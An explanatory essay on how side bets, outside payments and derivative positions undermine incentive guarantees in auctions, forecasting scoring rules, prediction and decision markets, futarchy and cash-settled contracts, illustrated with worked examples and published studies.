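# How side markets and outside bets undermine incentive mechanisms

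## What an incentive guarantee promises and what it assumes

An incentive mechanism is a set of rules, designed to produce a chosen behaviour, that turns participants' actions into outcomes and payoffs. Auctions, elections, forecasting contests, pay contracts and blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator) are all examples. Most come with an incentive guarantee, which is a proof or argument that each participant does best by behaving as the designer intends. The guarantee covers only the payoffs inside the mechanism. Participants may also have outside stakes, which are gains or losses elsewhere that depend on what happens in the mechanism. These can come from a bet on the result, an insurance contract, shares whose price will move, or a promised bribe. A market that trades in such stakes is a side market. If an outside stake is large enough, a participant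 does better by departing from the intended behaviour, and a designer who studies only the mechanism's own rules will not foresee this.

### A guarantee in numbers

Two people bid for a painting in a second-price auction. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays only the lower bid. One bidder, Ana, values the painting at $100. Her payoff is $100 minus the price if she wins and zero if she loses.

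In a second-price auction, Ana should bid exactly $100 for an item worth $100 to her. If she wins, she pays her rival's bid, so her own bid affects only whether she wins. If the rival bids $80, any bid above $80 earns her $20 and any bid below it earns her nothing. If the rival bids $110, she can win only by paying $110 for an item worth $100 to her. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) uses the same two cases to prove the general result that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the others do, and sometimes better.

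Many mechanisms offer only the weaker guarantee of a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no participant gains by departing alone. Truthful bidding by both people is a Nash equilibrium here, but so is an outcome in which the painting goes to the person who values it less. Suppose the rival values the painting at $80 and bids $200, while Ana bids zero. He gets the painting free, and she could outbid him only by paying $200, so neither gains by changing their bid alone. This kind of guarantee depends on what each participant expects the others to do, so a stake held by one person can change the best action for everyone else.

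Both guarantees assume something about what people want. According to *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful Utility Model*, the revenue guarantee for second-price auctions holds only for players with "classical utilities", who get value minus price when they win. In *Software and Bounded Rationality*, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) made the same point about blockchains, whose designers want honest participation to be in everyone's economic interest and assume that people have a fairly simple, defined set of objectives. Designers occasionally state what they exclude. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020), which analyses a way for participants with deposits at risk to generate a random number together, excludes side bets between the players on that number because such bets would make the randomness worth more than the model allows.

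### The same auction with a bet on the price

Ana now has a side bet, an outside stake with a counterparty who loses what she wins. Her bet is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. It pays her $50 if the painting sells for at least $120. She still values the painting at $100.

| Rival's bid | Ana bids $100 | Ana bids $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | wins at $80; total $20 | wins at $80; total $20 |
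| $110 | loses, price $100; total $0 | wins at $110; total −$10 |
| $150 | loses, price $100; total $0 | loses, price $120, contract pays; total $50 |

Against a rival who bids $150, the higher bid costs Ana nothing inside the auction and earns her $50 outside it, while the rival pays $20 more for the painting. Truthful bidding is therefore no longer dominant. Bidding $120 is not dominant either, because it loses $10 in the middle row, so Ana now has to guess what her rival will bid.

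The bookkeeping is simple:

*total payoff = inside payoff + outside stake*

The incentive margin is what a participant loses inside the mechanism by departing from the intended behaviour. A departure pays when it raises the expected value of the outside stake by more than the margin. (This treats people as caring only about expected money; someone using the contract to reduce risk would weigh that too.)

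Suppose Ana thinks her rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $200. Bidding $120 hurts her only when the rival bids between $100 and $120, which happens one time in ten and costs her $10 on average, so her margin from bidding truthfully is $1. The rival bids above $120 four times in ten, which makes the contract worth $20 to her if she bids $120. The contract is worth nothing if she bids truthfully, because the price then cannot exceed $100. Any payout above $2.50 would have been enough to make bidding $120 more profitable than bidding truthfully.

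The margin is also much thinner for small departures, because the loss grows with the square of the departure. A bid of $110 costs her 25 cents in expectation, and a bid of $101 costs a quarter of a cent. If her bet paid 25 cents for every dollar of the sale price, raising her bid from $100 to $101 would add about 12 cents to its expected payout, and her best bid would again be $120. If the bet paid one cent per dollar, her best bid would be about $101. A stake that pays in proportion to the price therefore always moves the bid, and a larger stake moves it further. An all-or-nothing choice, such as a yes-or-no vote, doesn't allow small departures, so a small stake may change nothing.

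*Charity Auctions* (Engers and McManus, 2002) works out this arithmetic for auctions in which nobody has placed a bet, but bidders are glad to see the charity collect money, whoever pays it. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bidder gains *k* for each unit of the price, the paper's second-price formula reduces to a bid of (*v* + *k*)/(1 + *k*) for a bidder with value *v*. On Ana's scale, with *k* at a quarter, someone who does not want the painting at all bids $40, Ana bids $120, and someone who values it at $200 bids $200. Bidders with little chance of winning raise their bids the most, since they are the most likely to set the price without having to pay it. If everyone has the same stake, the bids stay in the same order as the values, so the painting still goes to the person who values it most. But Ana sometimes outbids a rival who values it more if she is the only one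 with a stake.

Real bidders don't always bid as theory predicts. Haruvy and Popkowski Leszczyc (2015), in *The Loser's Bliss in Auctions with Price Externality*, ran second-price auctions in which every bidder gained in proportion to the sale price. With six bidders and a stake of three quarters of the price, sealed bids averaged about $19 above the bidders' values, though this result comes from only five sessions. With three bidders, the stake did not raise bids, although in theory the number of bidders should make no difference. People often seem to miss profitable departures from truthful bidding, at least at first. This gives a designer some reassurance if the participants are amateurs, but little if they are trading firms.

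### When the guarantee fails

An outside stake defeats an incentive guarantee when the participant's action affects some event, the participant can have a stake in that event, and the stake is worth more than the incentive margin.

A bidder's influence on the price depends partly on the auction's rules. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a losing bid has no effect on the price. But Ana could still raise the price by winning with a bid of $120. She would overpay by $20, but her $50 contract would leave her $30 ahead.

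Exposure to most events used to be hard to get, but it has become easier. In February 2026 a Pokémon card sold at auction for about $16.5 million, and Kotaku reported that users of the betting platform Polymarket could bet on whether the price would pass $7 million, $10 million, $12 million or $15 million. Kotaku accused nobody of wrongdoing, but its report shows that a public side market can exist for the price of a single auction lot.

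The size of the exposure doesn't depend on the value of what the mechanism allocates. Ana's margin was $1 because of the painting and her rival's likely bids, but her contract could have been for $50 or $50,000, provided someone would sell it to her.

### Where outside stakes come from

Ana may have held the interest from the start. Engers and McManus cite a 1994 paper by Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans in which children bid for the family farm and share the revenue equally. Each heir gains when a sibling pays more, though none of them set out to corrupt the auction. Banks can be in the same position when they bid in the auctions that fix payouts on credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default. In *CDS Auctions*, Paulos, Sultanum and Tobin found in regulatory data that some of the dealers in these auctions hold large swap positions.

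She may instead have bought the position for the purpose. A company planning a takeover can first buy a "toehold", a minority holding in its target. *Toeholds and Takeovers* (Bulow, Huang and Klemperer, 1998) describes each of the company's offers as both a bid for the other shares and an asking price for its own. The paper cites a data set of 1,353 takeover attempts in which about half of the initial bidders had toeholds. Many such holdings are years older than the offer, so it can be hard to tell whether a toehold was bought for the takeover. A toehold has little effect on the bidding if each bidder has a private value, as Ana does. The effect can be large if the company is worth the same to both bidders and each has only part of the information about its value. The toeholder bids aggressively, so the rival has more reason to fear that winning means overpaying, and bids less. That makes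 it safer for the toeholder to bid more, which lowers the rival's bid further, and so on.

Unlike an inherited position, a bought one depends on someone being willing to sell it. If Ana's counterparty knew that she was bidding and what she would do, he would ask at least $20 for her $50 contract. Since she also loses $1 in the auction, she would then have no reason to buy. Buying exposure to exploit it works only while counterparties underestimate the buyer's influence.

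An outsider can also promise a payment. A dealer who owns ten works by the same painter might offer Ana $50 if the sale price reaches $120. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies such outsiders, who seek to profit by offering players contracts that depend on the game's outcome and otherwise take no part in it. The promise can cost the outsider much less than its face value.

Finally, the participants can contract with each other. Suppose the rival values the painting at $130. If both bid truthfully, he pays $100 and gains $30, while Ana gets nothing. If he instead pays her $20 to bid zero, he gets the painting free and gains $110 after paying her, and the seller loses $100. A dominant strategy protects against individuals acting alone, not against deals like this, and a designer can't count on finding a rule that prevents them. *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information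 Environments* (2015) studies clearing houses that match two sides of a market. It proves that when people are initially unsure of their own preferences, no mechanism can stop them from signing side contracts that benefit all the signatories. When people know their own preferences but not other people's, some mechanisms do resist such contracts, as long as each contract involves only one person from each side.

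### Two neighbouring problems

Gaming the rules is a different failure. In a first-price auction, a bidder gains nothing by winning at her full value, so she bids less. Inside payoffs fully explain this, and a designer can find and fix the fault by analysing the rules, but that analysis would not have revealed Ana's contract.

Insider trading is also different, though regulators often handle the two together. In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, publicised two disciplinary cases from Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts. One trader was a political candidate who had bet on his own candidacy, breaking an exchange rule that bars anyone with direct or indirect influence over an outcome from trading on it (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, 2026). The other was an editor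 for a YouTube channel who had traded a contract related to the channel (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory*, 2026). *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) calls the editor's kind of case "informational risk" and the candidate's kind "structural risk". A bettor who has only knowledge takes money from the other side of the trade without changing the event, while a bettor with influence has a reason to change it. Some people have both, such as an editor who can alter a video before it goes out.

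### Szabo's small-game fallacy

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and lawyer known for his early work on digital contracts, described the problem in general terms on his blog Unenumerated (2015). He called it the "small-game fallacy", in which an analyst assumes a simple interaction under a few precise rules when the real participants are also playing longer and much more complicated games with many more players. Subjects in an economics experiment, for example, may cooperate because they will meet again after it ends, and an audit can go wrong because the fraudulent trades are off the books. In security protocols, incentive compatibility can "quickly disappear or reverse" once people can make opposite trades outside the system, by hedging a position or more than offsetting it. Szabo also applied the argument to prediction markets, since a large enough market on a person's death is also an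 assassination market.

Szabo's category includes bets and hedges as well as revenge, tribal loyalty and coercion, which are harder to price. He argued that neglecting larger games often leaves such analyses "useless or worse than useless" as guides to behaviour. That goes too far for bets and hedges. Ana's auction works as promised if nobody can sell her a contract on the price, and if somebody can, the designer can use the margin to work out how large a contract it takes to do damage.

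The usual reply is that the law already polices these gaps. Murder is illegal even if the murderer has bet on the death, courts can confiscate the profits of crime, and executives who sign false accounts risk prosecution. People have long been able to profit by betting against a company's stock and then burning down its offices, but they very rarely do it. This reply is valid but limited. In the terms used here, the threat of punishment is another outside stake, with a negative value.

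How much a penalty reduces the expected profit from such a bet depends on the odds of getting caught. Kalshi took back the candidate's $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. Even without the suspension, those terms make the bet unprofitable if the chance of detection is above about 11 percent. In a later CFTC case, a former congressman settled allegations that he had traded on an event he had the power to influence. He admitted no wrongdoing. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) lists the terms as about $17,500 in returned profits, a $17,500 penalty and a three-year trading ban. The financial terms alone would deter only someone who expects at least a 50 percent chance of being caught.

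The law also covers less than the reply suggests. The CFTC's main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, targets deception. Levin and colleagues note that it imposes no general duty to disclose private information, and that some trading venues forbid more than prosecutors may be able to pursue. Many outside stakes are also legal. The heir who bids up the family farm breaks no law, and neither does the donor who bids up a lot at a charity auction.

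## Forecasters who gain from what they report

People who pay for a forecast usually plan to act on it, so others have a reason to want a particular answer. A vaccine maker would like health officials to expect a bad flu season, and a candidate would like donors to think the race is winnable. The usual ways of paying for honest forecasts don't adjust for these interests. For the simplest payment rule, one line of algebra shows how much a given outside stake changes the forecast.

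### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports what they believe. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is one of the oldest. Suppose an analyst, Ben, reports a probability *r* that the coming winter will be snowy. Let *x* be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The rule pays him

*−a(x − r)²*

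where *a* is a sum of money that sets the size of the penalty. (Adding a fixed fee would make the job worth taking without changing his incentives.) If Ben believes the probability is *p*, he expects

*−a[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = −a(r − p)² − ap(1 − p)*

The last term doesn't depend on his report, so he does best by setting *r* equal to *p*. His incentive margin is *a(r − p)²*. As in Ana's auction, small departures from honesty cost him almost nothing. With *a* at $100, misstating his belief by 10 percentage points costs him $1 in expectation, and misstating it by one point costs a cent.

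Now suppose a ski-lift company pays Ben *b* for each unit of reported probability. He maximises *−a(r − p)² + br*, and his best report is

*r = p + b/(2a)*

With *a* at $100 and *b* at $20, which is 20 cents per percentage point, he reports 10 percentage points above his true belief. If he believes 60 percent, he reports 70 percent, giving up $1 in score to earn $2 more from the company. Multiplying *a* by ten would cut the shift to one percentage point, but whoever pays for the forecast would then have ten times as much money at stake.

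A reader who knows both *a* and *b* can subtract the 10 points, unless Ben has reported 100 percent. Readers can't tell an honest 70 from an inflated 60 if they don't know about the ski-lift company. Subtraction also fails if the company pays a lump sum for reaching a threshold, such as $4 for any forecast of at least 70 percent. Ben then reports exactly 70 whenever his belief is between 50 and 70, and nobody can recover his belief from the report.

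### Stakes in the event itself

Ben might own the ski lift instead. His outside stake then depends on the snow and not on his forecast. If he cares only about expected money, he stays truthful, because nothing he reports changes what he expects to earn from the lift. (A forecaster who can also cause the event is a different matter.)

A risk-averse forecaster has a reason to hedge. Suppose Ben will have $150,000 after a snowy winter and $100,000 after a dry one, and believes that each is equally likely. An extra dollar matters more to him in the dry winter, so he would like his forecasting payments to be higher then, and he can arrange this by reporting too low a chance of snow. Under the quadratic rule, his best report satisfies

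*r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (value of a dollar if it snows)/(value of a dollar if it doesn't)*

If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to his wealth, a common textbook assumption, the last fraction is about two thirds and he reports 40 percent. He under-reports the chance of snow even though he wants it to snow, whereas the ski-lift company's payment led him to exaggerate that chance.

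Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied this problem for scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. All three elicit true beliefs from people who value money linearly, but can fail when a person values money non-linearly and has another stake in the event. If the person has no other stake, their report under a scoring rule approaches their true belief as the payments shrink towards zero. Smaller payments don't help with Ben, because the reward for accuracy shrinks along with the value of the insurance. He reports about 40 percent whether the forecast pays $100 or $1.

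### Whether people hedge in practice

This question matters in practice to economists, who often pay subjects both for playing a game and for predicting what others will do. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether subjects use their predictions as insurance.

The experimenters first used a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If the first player opts out, both get 10 units. If the first player trusts the second, both get 14 when the second cooperates, but the first gets 7 and the second 17 when the second defects. Subjects also guessed how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate as second movers, and a quadratic rule rewarded accuracy. A risk-averse subject could trust and then hedge with a pessimistic guess. The experimenters paid 30 subjects for both tasks. To prevent hedging, they paid another 30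 at twice the exchange rate for only one task, chosen by a fair random draw after the subjects had finished. The two groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen subjects trusted in the group that could hedge and 17 in the other, and their average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards.

The second game made the opportunity to hedge obvious. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If they chose different letters, the one who played X got 16 units and the one who played Y got 14. Each could also earn up to 15 units by guessing the other's choice. A subject who played X and confidently guessed that the other would play X was sure to earn 15 or 16, while one who played X and confidently guessed Y would earn 31 or nothing.

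Here, 13 of the 40 subjects paid for both tasks chose a fully hedged combination, compared with 12 of the 74 paid for only one. That difference is at the edge of statistical significance, but the questionnaires show a clearer one, with 15 of the 40 explaining how to hedge, compared with two of the 74. Some of those who explained it chose not to hedge, because they expected others to play X for safety and did better by playing Y against them. Hedging by a few people can therefore change the behaviour of people who don't hedge, and experimenters may not notice because the two effects partly cancel out.

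Paying for one randomly chosen task works because a good result in the game can't make up for a bad guess when the subject is paid for only one of them. Subjects therefore do best to treat each task as if it were the only one. A few still gave answers that resembled hedging, choosing so that exactly one task would pay, which guaranteed them a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the other player did. They seem to have preferred known odds to relying on their own guess about a stranger.

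The remedy also requires an experimenter who controls both payments. Nobody can cancel Ben's ski-lift income based on a coin toss, so the remedy doesn't help when forecasters already have outside stakes.

### Traders with a stake in the price

A prediction market combines many people's forecasts by letting them trade contracts on an event. In Robin Hanson's version, a trader who moves the market's probability receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. With the quadratic rule and *a* at $100, a trader who thinks the event is 70 percent likely and finds the market at 40 percent expects to earn $9 by moving it to 70. Ban (2018) notes in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* that this payment rewards honesty only from traders who are risk-neutral and ignore the longer-term effects of their trades.

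*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies markets in which a trader profits from a high final price. In its example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a market to predict flu activity and orders vaccine accordingly. A vaccine maker trades once, then a second trader with separate information trades once, and the market closes. The paper uses a logarithmic scoring rule, but the same reasoning applies to the quadratic rule, which gives rounder numbers.

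Suppose the maker's private information puts the chance of a bad season at either 60 or 40 percent, and convincing the second trader that it is 60 earns the maker $9 in extra vaccine sales. Honest reporting can't be sustained, because a maker who believes 40 could report 60, losing $4 in the market but gaining $9 outside it. A second trader who knows about the stake would therefore stop believing reports of 60.

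A maker who really believes 60 can still convince the second trader of this by reporting 70. That costs the maker only $1, but it would cost a maker who believes 40 the full $9, so such a maker would no longer profit from bluffing. The second trader can then work out what the maker knows, add their own information and set the final price correctly.

This outcome requires that bluffing cost more for a maker with less favourable information, which always holds if the two traders' information is independent but can fail otherwise. The second trader must also know how much the maker's stake is worth, not just that it exists. There are also other equilibria in which information is lost.

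More information is lost when the second trader doesn't know whether the first has an outside stake. Suppose the first trader might be a vaccine maker. A disinterested trader whose estimate is 60 reports 60, but a vaccine maker whose estimate is 40 can copy that report for $4 and gain up to $9. Chen and colleagues prove that if the stake is large enough, no equilibrium lets the second trader always tell these two apart, however likely or unlikely it is that the first trader has a stake. If stakeholders are rare, the second trader loses little by taking reports at face value, but some information is always lost. Requiring traders to disclose their outside positions could therefore improve accuracy even if the law lets them keep those positions.

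*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers used market prices to help choose policies. The managers relied too little on those prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone also led to worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

The outside stake can also be a position in another market. Someone with good news about a company might push down the price in a small forecasting market and then buy cheaply in a larger one whose traders watch the small one. Dimitrov and Sami studied such linked markets in 2010 and, according to Chen and colleagues, established some properties of what the players earn in equilibrium but didn't work out the equilibria themselves.

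A second chance to trade in the same market can also tempt an expert to withhold information. In an example from Ban, an expert receives a private clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public receives one on Monday. Each clue is the true value plus or minus the same unknown error, so anyone who sees two different clues can average them to get the true value. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, the public has a 50 percent chance of knowing the true value on Monday. If the expert stays quiet, the expert has a 75 percent chance of being the first to announce it on Tuesday, which a logarithmic rule rewards very highly.

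### Whether manipulation makes prices less accurate

A manipulator who pushes a contract's price from 60 cents to 70 lets anyone who knows it is worth 60 sell it for an expected profit of 10 cents. Hanson and Ryan Oprea (2009) use this point to defend prediction markets. Manipulators lose money on average to informed traders, which raises the return to being informed. More people then do research or bring capital, and the price can become more accurate than it would be without the manipulator. In a laboratory market that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran in 2006, some traders had an incentive to distort the price, but the others adjusted their trading and the price was no less accurate.

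*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reviews some field evidence that points the same way. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf documented attempts to manipulate American election markets in the early twentieth century, when politicians often bet on themselves to look like winners. It is hard to tell whether such attempts worked, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election and didn't find lasting effects. Colin Camerer (1998) placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

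Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose whether to push the probability up by 5 points, push it down by 5 points or do nothing. They compared the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push undone |
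|---|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders narrowed the gap, mostly in the first week, but more than half of it remained after two months. A follow-up in markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

These pushes were cheap, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market in which a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency, or $2. The expected loss is smaller still, because the bettor gets contracts in return. Suppose the site's automated market maker holds 100 "yes" and 100 "no" contracts, so the price is 50 percent. Under the basic version of its pricing formula, 10 units buys about 19.1 "yes" contracts and moves the price to nearly 55 percent. If 50 percent was right, those contracts are worth about 9.5 units,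 so the push costs less than half a unit in expectation, which leaves very little money for an informed trader to collect.

The other big difference is what traders could infer from the price. In the laboratory, they knew that some participants wanted to distort it. On Manifold, someone with no strong view might reasonably have taken a move from 50 to 55 percent as a sign that another trader knew something, though a much larger move might have looked suspicious. Camerer's horse bettors, who see similar races every day, may also have had firmer views about the right odds than people betting on a war or a court case.

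Differences among the Manifold markets support this explanation. Pushes faded more in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching forecast on the site Metaculus. The average market had only 27 traders at the time of the bet, and about 9 percent had a matching forecast. Rhode and Strumpf's 15 bets were also too few to reveal a modest long-run effect.

A distortion can persist without making the forecast much less accurate. After 60 days, the average push had shrunk to about 2.8 points in each direction. If the original price was right, an error of that size adds about 0.0008 to the forecast's expected squared error, which is 0.25 for an honest forecast of 50 percent. This makes almost no difference to someone who reads the price for general information. But a lasting error of 3 points can be worth a great deal to a manipulator if a large order or a policy depends on whether the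 price crosses a threshold.

The subsidy argument is therefore strongest for busy markets where traders expect manipulation and have their own information. It is weakest for small markets on questions nobody else is forecasting, where a market price would be most useful.

### Markets whose price makes the decision

A decision market uses prices to choose an action. A company might open one market on whether project A would succeed if chosen and another for project B, then choose the project whose market has the higher price. It cancels all trades in the market for the rejected project, since nobody will learn how that project would have turned out.

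In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this rule gives traders a reason to lie even if they have no stake outside the market. Suppose A is correctly priced at 80 percent and B is priced at 40 percent, but a trader knows that B's true chance is 70 percent. If she only corrects B's price, the company still chooses A, cancels her trade and pays her nothing. If she also pushes A's price down to 60 percent, the company chooses B, the worse project, and she expects to earn $9 for improving B's forecast (with *a* at $100, as before). Her false trade in A costs her nothing because the company cancels it.

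Randomising the decision removes this temptation. The company might choose the leading project with a 90% chance and the trailing project with a 10% chance, and divide each trader's score by the probability of the choice it made. Correcting B's price is then worth $9 in expectation whether or not B leads, since a trade on the trailing project pays ten times as much one time in ten. Pushing A from 80 to 60 now costs $4 in expectation, so the trader does best by leaving A's price alone. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to build such a market from tradable contracts with the same expected payoffs as the scoring-rule version.

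This requires the company to choose, one time in ten, the project it believes is worse, and to keep that promise even when the project is expensive. It also doesn't remove outside stakes. A contractor who would earn $1,000 from project B could push A's price just below B's at an expected cost of about $1. That would raise the chance of B from 10 to 90 percent, which is worth $800 to the contractor.

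Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government that adopts a policy when conditional markets predict that it will improve an agreed measure of welfare. Some blockchain projects use the price of their own token as the measure. Traders buy and sell the token in two markets, one conditional on a proposal passing and the other on it failing. The proposal passes if the price in the "pass" market is sufficiently higher than the price in the "fail" market. Trades in the market whose condition isn't met are void.

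*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways to exploit this version. In one hypothetical case, a consultant asks for $1 million for work that the organisation doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the proposal passes only if the pass price is at least 2 percent above the fail price. The consultant therefore has to hold the pass price at $1.02 by buying every token that sceptics sell, losing 4 cents on each. If sceptics sell 10 million tokens, the consultant loses $400,000 on them and still gains $600,000 overall. If the proposal fails, the purchases are void and the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

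The sceptics received the subsidy that Hanson and Oprea's argument predicts, but there were too few of them to make the attack unprofitable, which would have required selling 25 million tokens. Many holders may think the proposal is slightly harmful and still prefer to keep their tokens, because selling in the pass market means giving up the investment if the proposal passes. Letting outsiders sell short would help, although they would risk losing money to a proposer who knows more than they do. A proposer can increase that risk by keeping the proposal's details vague.

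Other attacks work even when traders price both outcomes correctly. Suppose a firm that provides trading liquidity for the token asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to withdraw its services if the organisation refuses. The grant lowers the pass price to $0.99, but the threat lowers the fail price to $0.965, so the grant clears the 2 percent hurdle. The organisation would do better with a policy of always refusing threats, but its rule compares the two prices separately for each proposal.

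The pass price can also mislead because it reflects only the cases in which a proposal passes, and those may differ from the other cases in more than the proposal itself. Suppose a $600,000 marketing campaign has a 20 percent chance of including a promotion by a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it, so approving it without knowing whether the promotion will happen loses $280,000 on average. If traders expect approval mainly when the promotion is secured, they price the pass token for that case, and the price can rise enough for the campaign to be approved. Approving the campaign only with the promotion would be sensible, but the higher price could also lead to approval in some cases without it.

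*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends randomisation for this last problem. The organisation would cancel the trades in most markets and follow those markets' recommendations. In the rest, it would let the trades stand but decide at random. But this makes buying influence cheaper unless payouts rise to compensate. If trades stand in one market out of ten and half of those proposals pass on a coin toss, the consultant's expected loss falls from $400,000 to $20,000. The post would also have a reviewer reject threats and vague proposals before trading starts. It concedes that reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block proposals from other people, and that a better defence may exist.

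The writer of one forum reply disputes how much of this would happen. He recalls that Kleros, a blockchain project, received a request to fund an overpriced job, which might have cost holders 1 or 2 percent. He would have priced the token 5 to 10 percent lower if the request passed, because an organisation that approves one such payment will probably approve more. If enough holders think this way, the consultant's attack fails. At a pass value of $0.92, holding the price at $1.02 costs the consultant 10 cents a token, so the same 10 million tokens would use up the whole $1 million. The counterargument is that the 2 percent hurdle applies separately to each proposal, so one bad approval may reveal an existing weakness without making another more likely.

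## Derivative holders who move the price that pays them

A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends directly on the price of something else, such as gold, a share index or Bitcoin. A holder who also trades that asset can sometimes move its price enough to earn more on the contract than the trades cost. The holder doesn't need anyone else to act on the price, whereas a vaccine maker who inflates a flu forecast profits only if health officials act on it.

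### How cash settlement rewards a push

Some derivatives end in delivery, as when the seller of a wheat future hands over wheat. Others are cash-settled, so one side pays the other a sum based on a price or reading called the settlement price. Someone who buys a cash-settled future on 1,000 units at $100 receives $2,000 if the settlement price is $102 and pays $2,000 if it is $98.

When futures are settled by delivery, a trader can manipulate the price through a corner. The trader buys wheat futures and also buys up the available wheat, then charges the sellers of the futures a high price for the wheat they have promised to deliver. Cash settlement prevents this, but Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed, in a working paper published in 1992, that traders can still manipulate the price another way. A trader first buys futures, then buys the asset itself just before settlement. This pushes up the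 asset's price, and the futures pay out on the higher price. The trader then sells the asset as its price falls back, losing less on it than the futures gained. Someone who has sold futures can do the same in reverse, and neither trader needs to know anything about the asset's true value.

Suppose an asset trades at $100, and every 1,000 units bought raise its price by 1 cent. A trader holds futures on *N* units and buys *q* units of the asset just before settlement. If the price then returns to $100 and the trader can resell there, the push earns

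*profit = Nλq − λq²/2 − cq*

where *λ* is the price rise per unit bought and *c* is the trading fee per unit. The first term is the gain on the futures. The second is the loss on the asset, since the trader pays on average half of the price rise. The push is profitable if *q* is less than 2(*N* − *c*/*λ*), and half that amount is the most profitable size. With futures on 100,000 units and a fee of 10 cents, the results are:

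| Units bought | Price rise | Gain on futures | Loss on the asset | Fees | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.20 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| 90,000 | $0.90 | $90,000 | $40,500 | $9,000 | $40,500 |
| 180,000 | $1.80 | $180,000 | $162,000 | $18,000 | $0 |

Someone holding futures on a million units would earn $900,000 by buying the same 90,000 units, at the same cost of $49,500. The danger is therefore greatest when people can hold derivative positions that are large compared with trading in the asset.

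Ana could buy her contract cheaply only from someone who underestimated her influence on the auction. Derivative traders often make this mistake because they don't know who they are trading with and can't tell a manipulator's order from anyone else's. Kumar and Seppi also found that profits fall to zero as the number of competing manipulators grows.

*Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) studies traders who use cash-settled derivatives to insure against a risk rather than to speculate. They too can gain by moving the settlement price, and the resulting manipulation can leave all of them worse off. Going back to delivery isn't clearly better. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) shows that for any cash-settled future, an exchange could design a delivery-settled one that is harder for a large buyer to corner but easier for large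 sellers to manipulate.

Many newer derivatives are event contracts on whether a price will finish above a threshold. A small price rise is then worth nothing unless it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result. A push pays if

*total payout × increase in the chance of winning > loss on the asset + fees*

For example, someone holding 20,000 contracts that pay $1 each would profit on average from spending $1,200 to move the price if doing so raised the chance of winning by more than 6 percentage points. The original cost of the contracts no longer matters.

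### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

In February 2026, Polymarket launched an event contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high after five minutes as it was at the start. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used the contract to look for the kind of manipulation that Kumar and Seppi described.

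The settlement price comes from Chainlink, which is an oracle. An oracle is a person, vote or data feed that supplies a contract with information about the outside world. Chainlink combines Bitcoin prices from many exchanges, but trading on Binance, the largest, can move the combined price because arbitrageurs keep the exchanges' prices close together. Binance's price was typically within about 0.025 percent of Chainlink's, and it finished on the same side of the threshold as the official result about 85 percent of the time.

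In the median five-minute round, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The median price change over a round was less than 0.07 percent, so a manipulator only has to move the price slightly in the last few seconds, not outweigh all the Bitcoin trading in the round.

Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading during the 100 days from July 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts, with trading during the 56 days after the five-minute contracts launched. For each ten-second interval, they measured net order flow, the absolute difference between purchases and sales. Relative to the rest of the round, net order flow in the final ten seconds was about 50 percent higher after the launch than before. The price also moved about 15 percent more in those seconds. On average, a tenth of that movement reversed within the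 next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. The reversal suggests that some of the movement came from a temporary push, because a price change caused by real news should last.

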